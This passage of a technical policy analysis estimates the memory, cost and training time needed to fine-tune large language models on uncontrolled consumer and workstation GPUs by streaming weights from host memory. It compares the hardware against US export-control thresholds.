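One layer of a 72B dense model takes 1.8 GB at 16 bits, so two buffers fit easily on a gaming card. The experts in one layer of Kimi K3 take 59 GB. Two buffers of that size wouldn't fit on a 96 GB card, so a program would have to stream the experts in smaller groups.

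### When transfers cost no time

Loading a layer costs no time if the transfer finishes before the GPU is done with the previous layer. Suppose a layer has p parameters at 16 bits, the batch has N tokens, the link carries B bytes per second and the GPU does F operations per second. In the forward pass:

transfer time = 2p / B

computing time = 2pN / F

The transfer is hidden when N is at least F / B. The layer's size cancels out, so a 72B model needs about the same batch size as a 7B model. Yang and Wen also found in practice that the batch size at which the GPU stopped waiting hardly changed between 3B and 72B models.

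The table gives the threshold at each GPU's peak speed for 16-bit training. Real speeds are lower, so the real thresholds are too.

| GPU and link | Peak speed | Link speed, one way | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, PCIe Gen4 | 71 TFLOPS | 26 GB/s | 2,700 |
| RTX A6000, PCIe Gen4 | 155 TFLOPS | 26 GB/s | 6,000 |
| H200, PCIe Gen4 | 990 TFLOPS | 26 GB/s | 38,000 |
| GH200, NVLink-C2C | 990 TFLOPS | 450 GB/s | 2,200 |

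A slower GPU takes longer to process each batch, so a smaller batch is enough to keep it busy during the transfers. Offloading therefore suits gaming and workstation cards better than it suits an H200 on the same link.

MoE models need much larger batches, because the program has to move all the experts but each token uses only a few. The threshold is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 24 for gpt-oss-120b, 27 for K3 and 31 for Kimi K2.5. On an RTX A6000, K2.5 would need about 190,000 tokens per batch.

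In full fine-tuning, the GPU's backward pass through a layer must also take at least as long as returning that layer's gradients and updating its weights on the CPU. Yang and Wen timed these steps for one layer of a 14B model on a PC with an RTX 4090, using sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Sequences per batch | Backward pass on GPU | Gradient transfer | CPU update | GPU time / (transfer + update) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
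| 16 | 170 ms | 22 ms | 175 ms | 0.86 |
| 32 | 340 ms | 25 ms | 195 ms | 1.55 |
| 64 | 660 ms | 25 ms | 195 ms | 3.00 |

The last column should be at least 1. Yang and Wen print 0.66 for the first row, but their timings give 0.86. The CPU update takes about eight times as long as the transfer, so the CPU and its memory are the bottleneck on this PC, not PCIe. Even with 16 sequences, the GPU was busy 93% of the time.

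A large batch helps because the transfers and the update take the same time however many tokens the batch contains. Gradient accumulation gives only part of this benefit, because several small batches can share one CPU update but the program has to load all the weights again for each one.

Low-rank fine-tuning changes only the adapter, so it needs no large update on the CPU. In principle, someone could keep a 72B model's frozen 16-bit weights (144 GB) in host memory and stream them through a 24 GB card. Streaming them three times per batch would take about 17 seconds over PCIe Gen4.

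### Tests on a single GPU

Yuan and colleagues tested MegaTrain on an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000, neither of which 3A090 covers. Both cards were in a workstation with 251 GB of host memory. The researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

| Card | Model | Sequences per batch | GPU memory used | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 3B | 7 | 22.8 GB | 1,792 |
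| RTX 3090 | 7B | 5 | 22.6 GB | 768 |
| RTX 3090 | 14B | 3 | 21.1 GB | 341 |
| RTX A6000 | 3B | 15 | 46.7 GB | 2,153 |
| RTX A6000 | 7B | 12 | 44.7 GB | 1,219 |
| RTX A6000 | 14B | 9 | 44.6 GB | 641 |

These results are the most useful for an export-control analyst, who doesn't have to extrapolate from a controlled card. Ordinary full fine-tuning of a 14B model requires about 224 GB of state, more than eight 24 GB cards can hold, but here a single 24 GB card was enough. DeepSpeed's offloading ran out of GPU memory on the same model with both cards.

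The transfers probably added little time to the 14B run on the RTX 3090. One step took 72 seconds. Loading about 30 GB of weights three times should take 6 or 7 seconds on that machine's older PCIe Gen3 link, and most of that can happen while the GPU computes. The reported speed of 30 TFLOPS leaves out recomputation. Counting recomputation, the card ran at around 40 TFLOPS, a bit over half its peak.

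MegaTrain's largest run trained gpt-oss-120b on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. The run shows that host memory can hold the state of a 120B model, but because the H200 is export-controlled, it doesn't show that an uncontrolled card would train the model at a useful speed. The state barely fits, since it takes 1,440 GB even at 12 bytes per parameter.

Streaming doesn't seem to reduce quality. After training on a set of mathematics problems, a 7B model scored 88.99% with MegaTrain and 88.91% with ordinary training on the GPU. Removing the second weight buffer, which lets MegaTrain load the next layer in advance, cut its speed by 31%, so loading in advance accounts for much of its speed advantage.

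Yang and Wen report that SlideFormer can train a 123B model on one RTX 4090, but they don't state how much host memory that took. Their figures for a PC with 256 GB of host memory are more practical. On that machine, SlideFormer handled models up to 24B with almost no slowdown, and up to 90B when it also used a disk.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with SlideFormer's design. It keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in host memory and never moves weights to disk, so a 90B model should need 360 GB for the weights. In the 90B run, it must have stored the weights in 16 bits (180 GB) or put some of them on disk. The 24B model should also need slightly more memory than reported, since 12 bytes per parameter comes to 288 GB.

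Yang and Wen also write that a PC with 128 GB of memory and an RTX 4080 can fully fine-tune an 8B model at nearly full speed. The RTX 4080 has 16 GB of memory and a TPP of about 3,100, so it is outside 3A090. SlideFormer also reached over 95% of peak performance on an AMD gaming card, the RX 7900 XT.

### Several GPUs sharing one host

Adding GPUs to the same computer doesn't speed up training proportionally, because they share its memory, CPU and PCIe links. In a simple design, every GPU loads its own copy of each layer and returns its own gradients, so four GPUs cause four times the traffic of one. Yang and colleagues found that one GPU in an A800 server received weights at 15.6 GB/s, but two loading at once received only 8.7 GB/s each. Doubling the CPU cores from 16 to 32 sped up the update by at most 10%.

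The SlideDP system adds up the gradients on the GPUs before returning a single set. It also selects between sending whole layers to every GPU and sending each GPU a piece, which the GPUs then exchange. Sending pieces was faster when the A800s had NVLink and slower without it, so gaming cards will probably do better with whole layers.

With a 14B model and a fixed total batch, going from four to eight A800s cut SlideDP's time per step from 29.6 to 15.3 seconds, while SlideFormer's stayed at around 43 seconds.

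SlideDP fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on four RTX 4090s in a workstation with 1 TiB of host memory. It reached 240 TFLOPS, which works out to about 550 tokens per second. Models up to 32B ran at 429–470 TFLOPS. Four RTX 4090Ds, which 3A090 does not cover, should do the same job a little more slowly.

### How much host memory streaming takes

Published figures for host memory differ by a factor of four. Yuan and colleagues give 12 bytes per parameter as the minimum for MegaTrain, or 168 GB for a 14B model. But they report only 103.7 GB for the 14B run on the RTX 3090, about 7 bytes per parameter. In the test with stacked layers, a 14.1B model took 145 GB.

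If the stacked-layer figures are in GiB, all five that the paper gives equal 10 bytes per parameter plus 13–17 GiB. The 12 bytes per parameter fall to 10 if the program never stores the whole model's gradients at once. It doesn't have to, because the CPU can use each layer's gradients as soon as they arrive.

The RTX 3090 figure is harder to explain. It would make sense if the program had stored Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32, because the state would then take 6 bytes per parameter, or about 89 GB, plus buffers. It would also make sense if the measurement missed some of the memory. The paper mentions neither possibility, so it would be unwise to buy 128 GB of memory for a 14B model based on that figure.

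Yang and colleagues, by contrast, measured 211–212 GiB for MegaTrain with an 8B model, or about 28 bytes per parameter. They used four GPUs, each of which may need its own buffers and space for returned gradients, so their result doesn't directly contradict the single-GPU results. They may also have tuned MegaTrain less well than their own competing system.

SlideDP took 106–109 GiB for the same 8B model. Across models up to 32B, its host memory grew by 14.2 GiB (15.2 GB) per billion parameters, compared with 19.8–22.9 GiB for the other systems. At SlideDP's rate, the 72B model would take about 1,022 GiB, nearly all of the machine's 1 TiB. The 72B run worked, so the rate probably slightly overstates the memory needed for models of that size.

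Batch size also affects host memory if the program moves activations there. With a 14B model on four H100s and 128 sequences per GPU, SlideDP used 502 GiB of host memory when it moved all the saved activations to the host, and 313 GiB when it kept most of them on the GPUs.

I would treat 12 bytes per parameter as optimistic and about 15 as realistic for planning a full fine-tuning run.

 That puts a 72B model at roughly 0.9 to 1.1 TB.

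### Moving the optimizer state to disk

Solid-state disks are much cheaper than memory, but they are so slow that moving data to and from them takes up most of the running time. In *MLP-Offload*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2025) trained a 20B model on a server with four H100s. A training step took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer state in host memory, and 67 seconds with it on disk.

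The last figure is roughly what you would expect from the disk's speed. The program has to read 12 bytes per parameter and write them back, which comes to 480 GB for a 20B model. Moving that much data in 67 seconds requires about 7 GB/s. For larger models, Maurya and colleagues found that disk traffic took up 99% of the update time.

Yang and Wen report a much smaller slowdown. With SlideFormer, moving data to disk cut host memory use by 60–80% and speed by 30–50%. Larger batches probably explain the difference, because disk traffic is the same for every step and a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. Speed also rose almost in proportion to the number of disks. They recommend moving the optimizer state to disk first, and moving activations only for the largest models or when memory is very limited.

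Older results with disks may not carry over to other machines. When Yuan and colleagues tried to reproduce Ratel, a 2025 system for fine-tuning a 100B model on a gaming card, they got 2 to 11 TFLOPS on a GH200, compared with over 250 for MegaTrain. They suspect the disks slowed it down.

Writing also wears disks out. Full fine-tuning of a 72B model would write 864 GB per step, so a 2 TB consumer disk rated for 1,200 TB of writes would reach that limit after about 1,400 steps.

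### Computing the experts on the CPU

For large MoE models, it can be better to leave the experts in host memory and let the CPU compute them, as KVCache-AI's KTransformers does. The GPU runs attention and sends the results to the CPU, which runs the chosen experts and sends back their output. In DeepSeek-V3, the attention results for 512 tokens take about 7 MB per layer, while the layer's experts take 22.5 GB at 16 bits, so moving the results instead of the weights cuts traffic by a factor of about 3,000.

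KVCache-AI used this method for low-rank fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671B parameters. The machine had two RTX 4090s with 48 GB each and an Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C server CPU. The run used about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2–1.3 TB of system memory, and processed 40 tokens per second.

NVIDIA sells the RTX 4090 only with 24 GB, so the cards in the test were modified. KVCache-AI says two to four ordinary 24 GB cards are enough, but two have only 48 GB, too little for a 70 GB job, and three have 72 GB, which would barely hold it. Two RTX A6000s, which are outside 3A090, have 96 GB in total, the same as the cards in the test.

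Each step took 203 seconds for 8,192 tokens, which the program processed as 16 sequences of 512. At the CPU speed that KVCache-AI measured, around 18 TFLOPS, the experts' arithmetic should take about 50 seconds. Reading the weights from memory probably explains much of the rest. Nearly every expert gets some tokens from each sequence, so for each sequence the CPU reads about 1.3 TB of weights in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Over 16 sequences that is 42 TB, which takes about 200 seconds at a typical server's memory bandwidth of 200 GB/s. If this is right, longer sequences would raise the speed considerably.

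The adapted model improved on both tasks that KVCache-AI scored. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 14B model they trained the same way. BLEU-4 measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | 14B before | 14B after | 671B before | 671B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African medical exam, multiple choice | 6.5% | 48.1% | 58.3% | 79.3% |
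| African medical exam, short answers (BLEU-4) | 7.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 | 24.5 |
| Imitating a translated style (BLEU-4) | 2.9 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 |

The large model was much better at medicine but hardly better at style, so someone who only wants a certain style has little reason to train 671B parameters. The 14B model's first score is far below what guessing would normally give, which suggests it often failed to answer in the required format. Some of its gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than medical knowledge.

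KVCache-AI presents its tests as evidence that the system works, not as a basis for general conclusions about the method. The tests mostly used single datasets with at most 20,000 examples, and KVCache-AI says stronger claims would need more data and repeated runs.

Streaming the weights to the GPU could be faster than KTransformers for large batches. DeepSeek-V3's 16-bit weights take about 52 seconds to cross PCIe Gen4, so three passes take about 155 seconds. This limits training to at most 53 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens per batch, which is close to what KTransformers achieved. With 65,536 tokens per batch, the limit rises to over 400 tokens per second, if the GPU can keep up and the activations fit. The largest MoE model in the streaming tests above is gpt-oss-120b, so these figures for DeepSeek-V3 are only calculations.

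### Later versions and Kimi models

KVCache-AI has since extended the software to bigger models. The update log in its *KTransformers* manual lists fine-tuning for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and for K2.5 in January 2026.

*KTransformers v0.6.1*, an April 2026 release notice from KVCache-AI, describes a rebuilt fine-tuning system. The system trains 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload in KVCache-AI's benchmarks and uses about half as much host memory as its previous version. KVCache-AI cautions that these results depend on the model, hardware and settings.

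Half of 1.3 TB is 650 GB, which is less than DeepSeek-V3's experts take up at 16 bits per weight. If the saving applies to that model, the new version must store the experts at 8 bits per weight or fewer. The manual's instructions for the older version require 16-bit weights as input, although the program can convert them to 8 bits for the CPU.

Precision matters even more for the Kimi models. A server with 2–4 TB of memory can hold K2.5's weights at 8 bits, and at 16 bits if it has somewhat more than 2 TB. K3's weights are too big for such a server at 16 bits, but they take 2.8 TB at 8 bits and less in their released 4-bit form. LMSYS have shown that an adapter can learn on top of K3's 4-bit weights, but ran both the training and the model's attempts at problems on GPUs. Doing the same with the experts on a CPU would need software that can handle K3's format.

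### What the memory costs

Yuan and colleagues give a price of $5–12 per GB for server memory, which is far too low after the price increases of 2026. Apple's upgrade price of about $37 per GB is a rough guide to current prices, though server memory may cost more or less.

The table gives the host memory for full fine-tuning by streaming. The costs use the higher memory figure.

| Model | At 12 bytes per parameter | At SlideDP's measured rate | Cost at $12 per GB | Cost at $37 per GB |
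|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 84 GB | 107 GB | $1,300 | $3,900 |
| 14B | 168 GB | 213 GB | $2,600 | $7,900 |
| 32B | 384 GB | 488 GB | $5,900 | $18,000 |
| 72B | 864 GB | 1.1 TB | $13,000 | $41,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.4 TB | 1.8 TB | $22,000 | $68,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 8.1 TB | 10.2 TB | $123,000 | $379,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1T) | 12 TB | 15.2 TB | $183,000 | $564,000 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 33.6 TB | 42.7 TB | $512,000 | $1.6 million |

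Even at the higher price, memory for the 72B model costs less than the datacenter chips that could hold the same state. The model would need at least fifteen 80 GB chips, and Horizon-LM gives prices of around $60,000 for one high-end accelerator and more than $510,000 for a full server.

A server with 4 TB of memory can hold the full training state of a model with about 260B parameters, or 330B at the minimum of 12 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 and the Kimi models are much larger, so fully fine-tuning them this way would take several linked servers or a lot of disk traffic. Low-rank fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 with KTransformers needs 1.3 TB of memory, which would cost $16,000 to $48,000.

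### Whether the servers and CPUs are controlled

The workstation with four RTX 4090s falls under entry 4A090 because of its GPUs, while the same machine with RTX 3090s or A6000s normally doesn't.

The CPU also needs checking, because the TPP formula applies to CPUs as well as GPUs. Recent Intel server CPUs have matrix hardware called AMX, which KTransformers uses for its fastest mode. These CPUs are designed for datacenters, so Note 2 doesn't exempt them.

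AMX can do 1,024 16-bit operations per core in each clock cycle. The Xeon in the DeepSeek-V3 test has 48 cores and a base clock of 2.4 GHz, which gives 118 TFLOPS and a TPP of about 1,900. Its silicon covers roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 1.2, too low for any row of 3A090. It would reach the limits of 3A090.b.1 only if all its cores ran AMX at about 3.3 GHz.

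Newer CPUs are closer to the limits. One with 128 such cores at 2 GHz would have a TPP of about 4,200, so its export status would depend on its silicon area. Anyone relying on such a chip should check the maker's export classification. KTransformers can also fine-tune, more slowly, on CPUs without AMX, including older Intel and AMD models that do far less matrix arithmetic.

Selling hardware that falls outside these entries can still be illegal, depending on the buyer, because separate US rules restrict exports of many ordinary processors and computers to military users in China.

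## Computing how long the run takes

A job that fits in memory can still take months. The time depends on how much arithmetic each token needs, how many tokens the run processes, and how fast the hardware really works:

time = c × active parameters × tokens / sustained operations per second

For full fine-tuning, c is about 6 operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, and the backward pass takes 4: 2 for the error signal and 2 for the gradients of the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so c falls to about 4, plus a little for the adapter. Full recomputation runs the forward pass a second time, which raises c to 8 for full fine-tuning and 6 for low-rank.

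"Tokens" means tokens processed, so three passes over a dataset count three times. For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, this calculation uses only the active parameters, while the memory calculation uses all of them.

### Peak and sustained speed

Dividing the number of operations by a card's peak speed greatly underestimates how long the run takes. The 14B model that Yuan and colleagues trained has 14.8 billion parameters, so training it on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 14.8 billion × 100 million, or 8.9 × 10¹⁸, operations. That would take 17 hours at the RTX 3090's nominal 142 TFLOPS, but it takes 3.4 days at the 30 TFLOPS the card sustained.

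The RTX A6000 reached 37% of its nominal peak on the same model, and an A100 reached 39%. Chips in large clusters also run well below their peak. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOPS per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit precision, which is 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak. If nobody has measured a particular combination of model and card, 20–40% of the peak is a reasonable guess.

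Published speeds, including the 30 TFLOPS figure, usually don't count the operations in the recomputed forward pass. With such a figure, c should be 6 even if the program recomputes everything, because the lower speed already reflects the extra work.

### Durations from measured speeds

Using a measured number of tokens per second avoids these problems. The table converts the speeds of several runs into durations. The 32B and 72B speeds come from SlideDP's TFLOPS figures. The 35B model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model with about 3B active parameters. In *OOM*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained it with a newer system from some of SlideDP's developers.

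| Run | Tokens per second | 5 million tokens | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full, RTX 3090 | 768 | 1.8 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 14B, full, RTX 3090 | 341 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| 14B, full, RTX A6000 | 641 | 2.2 hours | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| 32B, full, four RTX 4090s | about 2,200 | 38 minutes | 13 hours | 5 days |
| 72B, full, four RTX 4090s | about 550 | 2.5 hours | 2.1 days | 21 days |
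| 35B MoE, full, four RTX 4090s | 11,600 | 7 minutes | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| 671B MoE, low-rank, two RTX 4090s and a server CPU | 40 | 1.4 days | 29 days | 287 days |

Only the runs in the first three rows used cards that are not export-controlled. Fine-tuning the 72B model on 100 million tokens should take about 2.4 days on four of the slightly slower RTX 4090Ds.

The 35B MoE model trains about 20 times as fast as the dense 72B model on the same kind of cards. Someone who can choose the base model can therefore save more time by picking one with few active parameters than by buying more cards.

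The 671B figure may be out of date because it predates KVCache-AI's rebuilt software. The release notes for the rebuilt software give no new speed for a model of that size. Yang and colleagues tested a recent version of KTransformers in their OOM experiments and got a much worse result. KTransformers processed 659–803 tokens per second when fully fine-tuning the 35B model on an H100 server, and OOM was 26 to 60 times as fast. ZeRO-Offload was at least eight times as fast as KTransformers in the same tests.

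The two results don't directly contradict each other, because KVCache-AI measured low-rank fine-tuning, while the OOM tests changed every weight, used four H100s, and processed at least 65,000 tokens per update. If streaming is also faster for DeepSeek-V3, training at the limit of about 400 tokens per second calculated earlier would cut the time for 100 million tokens from 29 days to about 3. Nobody seems to have published results from such a run on cards that aren't export-controlled.

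### How big real datasets are

Most fine-tuning datasets have between a few million and a few hundred million tokens. KVCache-AI's tests used at most 20,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens in total. MetaMathQA, the set of mathematics problems that Yuan and colleagues used, has about 395,000 question-and-answer pairs. Biderman and colleagues, who also used it, counted 103 million tokens, about 260 per pair.

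The table gives the time for one pass over datasets mentioned earlier. The size of the reasoning set is an estimate that assumes 5,000 tokens per solution.

| Dataset | Tokens | 14B on an RTX 3090 | 72B on four RTX 4090s | 671B, low-rank, with CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 short examples | up to 10M | 8 hours | 5 hours | 3 days |
| Code instructions | 73M | 2.5 days | 1.5 days | 21 days |
| MetaMathQA | 103M | 3.5 days | 2.2 days | 30 days |
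| 350,000 reasoning solutions | about 1.75B | 59 days | 37 days | 1.4 years |
| Plain code for continued pretraining | 20B | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 16 years |

The last row matters most for export controls, because the only purpose that clearly required full fine-tuning also takes years on a few cheap cards. The choice of model still makes a big difference, since the 35B MoE model would process 20 billion tokens in about 20 days on four RTX 4090s.

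If ChatBIT's 100,000 or so dialogue records averaged 300 tokens, one pass over them with a 13B model would take about a day on a single RTX 3090, even with full fine-tuning.

In *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), low-rank training on 80,000 MetaMathQA samples took 17–20 minutes on eight H800s, which are export-controlled datacenter chips. The model was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the smaller relative of V3 that KVCache-AI also trained. On one GPU, with one 2,048-token sequence at a time, the job peaked at 42–46 GB of memory, so it should just fit on a 48 GB RTX A6000. Eight H800s have about 51 times the peak speed of one A6000, so the same job would take 14 to 17 hours on one A6000 if that card reached the same share of its peak.

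### Batch size

On four H100s, OOM's speed on the 35B model rose from 17,400 to 47,000 tokens per second as the batch grew from 16 to 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Larger batches have a similar effect on gaming cards. Yang and colleagues measured SlideDP with an 8B model on four RTX 4090s at 3,465 tokens per second with 8 sequences per card and about 9,700 with 64.

But a bigger batch means fewer updates. OOM's 11,600 tokens per second on RTX 4090s required about a million tokens per update, so a dataset of 5 million tokens would give the model only five updates per pass, which is probably too few to learn much. The 14B run on the RTX 3090 used 24,576 tokens per update, or about 200 updates for the same dataset. The five-million-token column in the table of durations is therefore too optimistic for the multi-card runs. This rarely matters for small datasets, because the run is short anyway.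 At 3,465 tokens per second, the 8B model still takes only 24 minutes to train on 5 million tokens.

Spare GPU memory can recover some of the lost speed. With 16 sequences per card, SlideDP trained the 8B model 13% faster when it kept the saved activations on the GPU and changed the size of its transfers. On H100s, keeping more activations and skipping recomputation in 9 of a 14B model's 40 layers increased training speed by 12%.

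### Long sequences

The 6-operation rule leaves out attention between tokens. Yuan and colleagues add 12 × L × H × T operations per token, where L is the number of layers, H the width and T the sequence length. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raises the total by 27% at 8,192 tokens and more than doubles it at 32,768. The formula counts every pair of tokens, but each token attends only to earlier ones, so software that skips the unused half performs only about half of these added operations.

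At very long lengths attention takes nearly all the time. On a GH200, the speed for a 7B model fell from about 6,000 tokens per second with 1,000-token sequences to 600 with 512,000-token sequences. (The same paper's time for 128,000 tokens, 26 seconds, looks too short. By its own formula the chip would have had to run at over 1,000 TFLOPS, slightly above its peak.)

Some recent models slow down less as sequences get longer. Only 10 of the 40 layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B use full attention. OOM trained it on four H100s at 22,400 tokens per second with 64,000-token sequences and 5,900 with million-token sequences, so making the sequences 16 times as long reduced the speed by a factor of 3.8.

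### Trial runs and testing

Few people get a good model from their first run. Trying two ranks with three learning rates each takes six runs. At 100 million tokens per run, that is 20 days for the 14B model on an RTX 3090 and almost six months for the 671B model at 40 tokens per second. Someone with slow hardware has to do most of these trials on a small sample of the data or a small model.

GPU time adds up quickly across the many runs of a research project. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) limited runs to 20 hours for 4B models and 40 hours for 8B models, but all the experiments together used about 80,000 hours of H200 time, which would take one GPU about nine years. That project compared training methods, so a user who wants only one adapted model would need far less time.

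Testing a model can take longer than training it. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a three-pass low-rank run took an estimated 11 hours on one H100, while evaluating one model on all four tasks took 36–44 hours. The paper also trained models on preferences using DPO, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. That took 33 hours, three times as long as the first run, and the number of operations explains the difference fairly well. DPO processes two answers per example and runs each through the original model as well. If the answers are about equally long, this takes 2 × (4 + 2) = 12 operations per parameter instead of 4.

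### Reinforcement learning

In the methods so far, the training text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning the model has to write it. One update with GRPO, the method in most of the runs below, works like this:

1. The model generates several answers to each prompt, usually 4 to 8.
2. A program or another model scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt.
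4. It updates the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The next update should use answers from the improved model, so the cycle starts again.

Generation takes only about 2 operations per parameter per token, less than training does, but its speed is limited because the GPU must read all the active weights for each new token. An RTX A6000 reads 768 GB per second, so a 7B model with 14 GB of weights can generate at most 55 tokens per second for a single answer. Generating many answers together increases the total tokens per second, because they share each read of the weights, but it doesn't reduce the time the longest answer takes. An 8,192-token answer takes at least 2.5 minutes on this card, so 300 updates that each wait for one such answer take at least 12 hours, not counting training.

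Generating answers together also takes memory. For every token, the GPU stores intermediate attention results called keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. This KV cache takes 57 KB per token in Qwen2.5-7B and 328 KB in Qwen2.5-72B.

Fast generation programs usually also keep their own copy of the model. With an adapter, generation and training can share the frozen weights if the software supports it. The next table gives estimates of the memory QLoRA needs with 32 answers of 4,096 tokens being generated at once. The "shared" column is for a program that uses one set of 4-bit weights and alternates between generating and training, so the cache and the training activations never need space at the same time.

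| Model | QLoRA on existing text | KV cache | Reinforcement learning, separate copy | Reinforcement learning, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 GB | 8 GB | 26 GB | 14 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 GB | 26 GB | 55 GB | 37 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30 GB | 34 GB | 83 GB | 56 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57 GB | 43 GB | 141 GB | 87 GB |

A user can shrink the cache by generating fewer answers at a time, but generation then takes longer. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 70 KB per token, so its cache is small for a model of its size. Full fine-tuning normally needs a separate 16-bit copy of the weights for generation, which takes another 144 GB for the 72B model. The program has to refresh that copy after every update.

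A third model, the judge, may score the answers. The judge in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) needed its own GPU. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on one RTX PRO 6000 workstation card with six answers per prompt. Its judge ran on a commercial cloud service, which left the card free, but the judge checked each criterion in a separate call, and these calls took up most of the running time. A faster card would hardly have shortened that run. For mathematics problems with a known answer, a simple program can check the model's answers almost instantly, which avoids this delay.

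### Reinforcement learning on a few GPUs

Small runs are quick. The safety experiments just mentioned took 15 to 40 minutes each, for 300 updates with answers of up to 256 tokens. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) used about 28 GB of one A100's memory to train rank-128 adapters, with four answers of up to 700 tokens per prompt. That would fit on a 32 GB card that isn't export-controlled, although the 14B judge model would need memory elsewhere.

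A more typical run takes about a day on several datacenter chips. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), QLoRA training with eight answers of up to 512 tokens per prompt took 16–22 hours on four H100s. An H100 has 4.4 times the memory bandwidth and 6.4 times the peak arithmetic speed of an RTX A6000, so four A6000s would need roughly three to six days if the job fit in their memory.

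Training with longer answers can require generating many more tokens. *CARL* (2026) allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens and trained on eight A100s, setting aside 60% of each GPU's memory for the generation program. Even if its batch size of 64 counts answers rather than prompts, 150 updates could require generating up to 79 million tokens.

QeRL (2025) trained a 32B model with reinforcement learning on a single 80 GB H100 by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. This also speeds up generation because the GPU reads fewer bytes per token. An 84 GB workstation card would have enough memory for the same job but would be much slower.

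*SpecFit* (2026) reports generating text on one RTX 4090 with an MoE model too big for GPU memory, keeping most of the experts in host memory. Plain generation ran at 2.7 tokens per second. Caching frequently used experts and guessing several tokens ahead raised the speed to 6.7 tokens per second, at which one 8,192-token answer takes about 20 minutes.

Large batches and using the CPU alongside the GPU speed up generation. *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026) describes a system that generated 4,096-token answers to 180 prompts at once, at a combined 134.6 tokens per second. Each batch takes an hour and a half, so 300 updates would take 19 days for generation alone.

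KVCache-AI reports 87.6 output tokens per second from DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and structure as DeepSeek-V3. The test machine had a server CPU and eight L20s, datacenter cards that NVIDIA made for China. The L20's TPP is about 1,900 and its performance density is just under 3.2, so it is outside 3A090. A run of 300 updates, each with 64 answers of 1,000 tokens, would involve about 19 million tokens. Generating them would take 2.5 days, and training on them at 40 tokens per second would take another 5.5. With 8,192-token answers, the total would be 66 days. Training is slower than generation here because both speeds come from software that relies on the CPU. Keeping both copies in host memory would take about 2 TB.

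A program can also avoid holding both copies by generating answers for many updates in advance. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tests an extreme version with only four rounds of generation, each followed by 1,024 updates. A machine with little memory could then load the generation program just four times per run. But most updates would use answers from an outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable, so the paper adds a correction.

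### More cards and slower networks

Adding cards to one machine shortens the run if each card has enough work. SlideDP achieved 95–98% of the ideal speed-up on a 32B model when it went from two to eight A800s with 64 sequences per card.

Separate machines each have their own host memory, but an ordinary office network carries only 1 gigabit per second (0.125 GB/s), about 1/200 the speed of PCIe Gen4. In full fine-tuning of a 72B model, each machine would have to send 144 GB of gradients per update, which takes 19 minutes. A rank-16 adapter for the same model has only 421 MB of 16-bit gradients, which take 3.4 seconds to send. An RTX 3090 takes at least 25 seconds to process one 4,096-token sequence, so two machines that each hold the whole 4-bit model could train one adapter together and spend little of their time sending gradients.

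Splitting the model by layers also works over such a network in principle, and unlike exchanging gradients, it pools the machines' memory. Each machine passes 67 MB per sequence to the next, which takes about half a second.

Full fine-tuning requires the machines to communicate less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each machine trains alone for around 500 steps before the machines combine their changes. On small language models, DiLoCo with eight workers matched ordinary synchronized training while exchanging 500 times less data. The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10B model, on H100s on three continents, and reported that the GPUs spent 83% of the time computing.

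Both of those were pretraining runs, and fine-tuning may not benefit as much. A dataset of 5 million tokens gives about 200 updates at 24,576 tokens each, so machines that combine their work every 500 steps would do so only once, at the end. Each machine must also be able to train the whole model by itself. DiLoCo therefore suits runs of a billion tokens or more, where several machines with streaming software could shorten a month-long run to about a week.

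Reinforcement learning is less affected by slow networks, because machines that only generate answers send back text and occasionally receive new weights. Prime Intellect trained the 32B model INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with scattered machines generating the answers and a central group of GPUs doing the training. Sending out new weights took about 14 minutes, so the machines kept generating answers with slightly old weights in the meantime. With an adapter, each machine would download only a few hundred megabytes per update.

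## When datacenter chips become unavoidable

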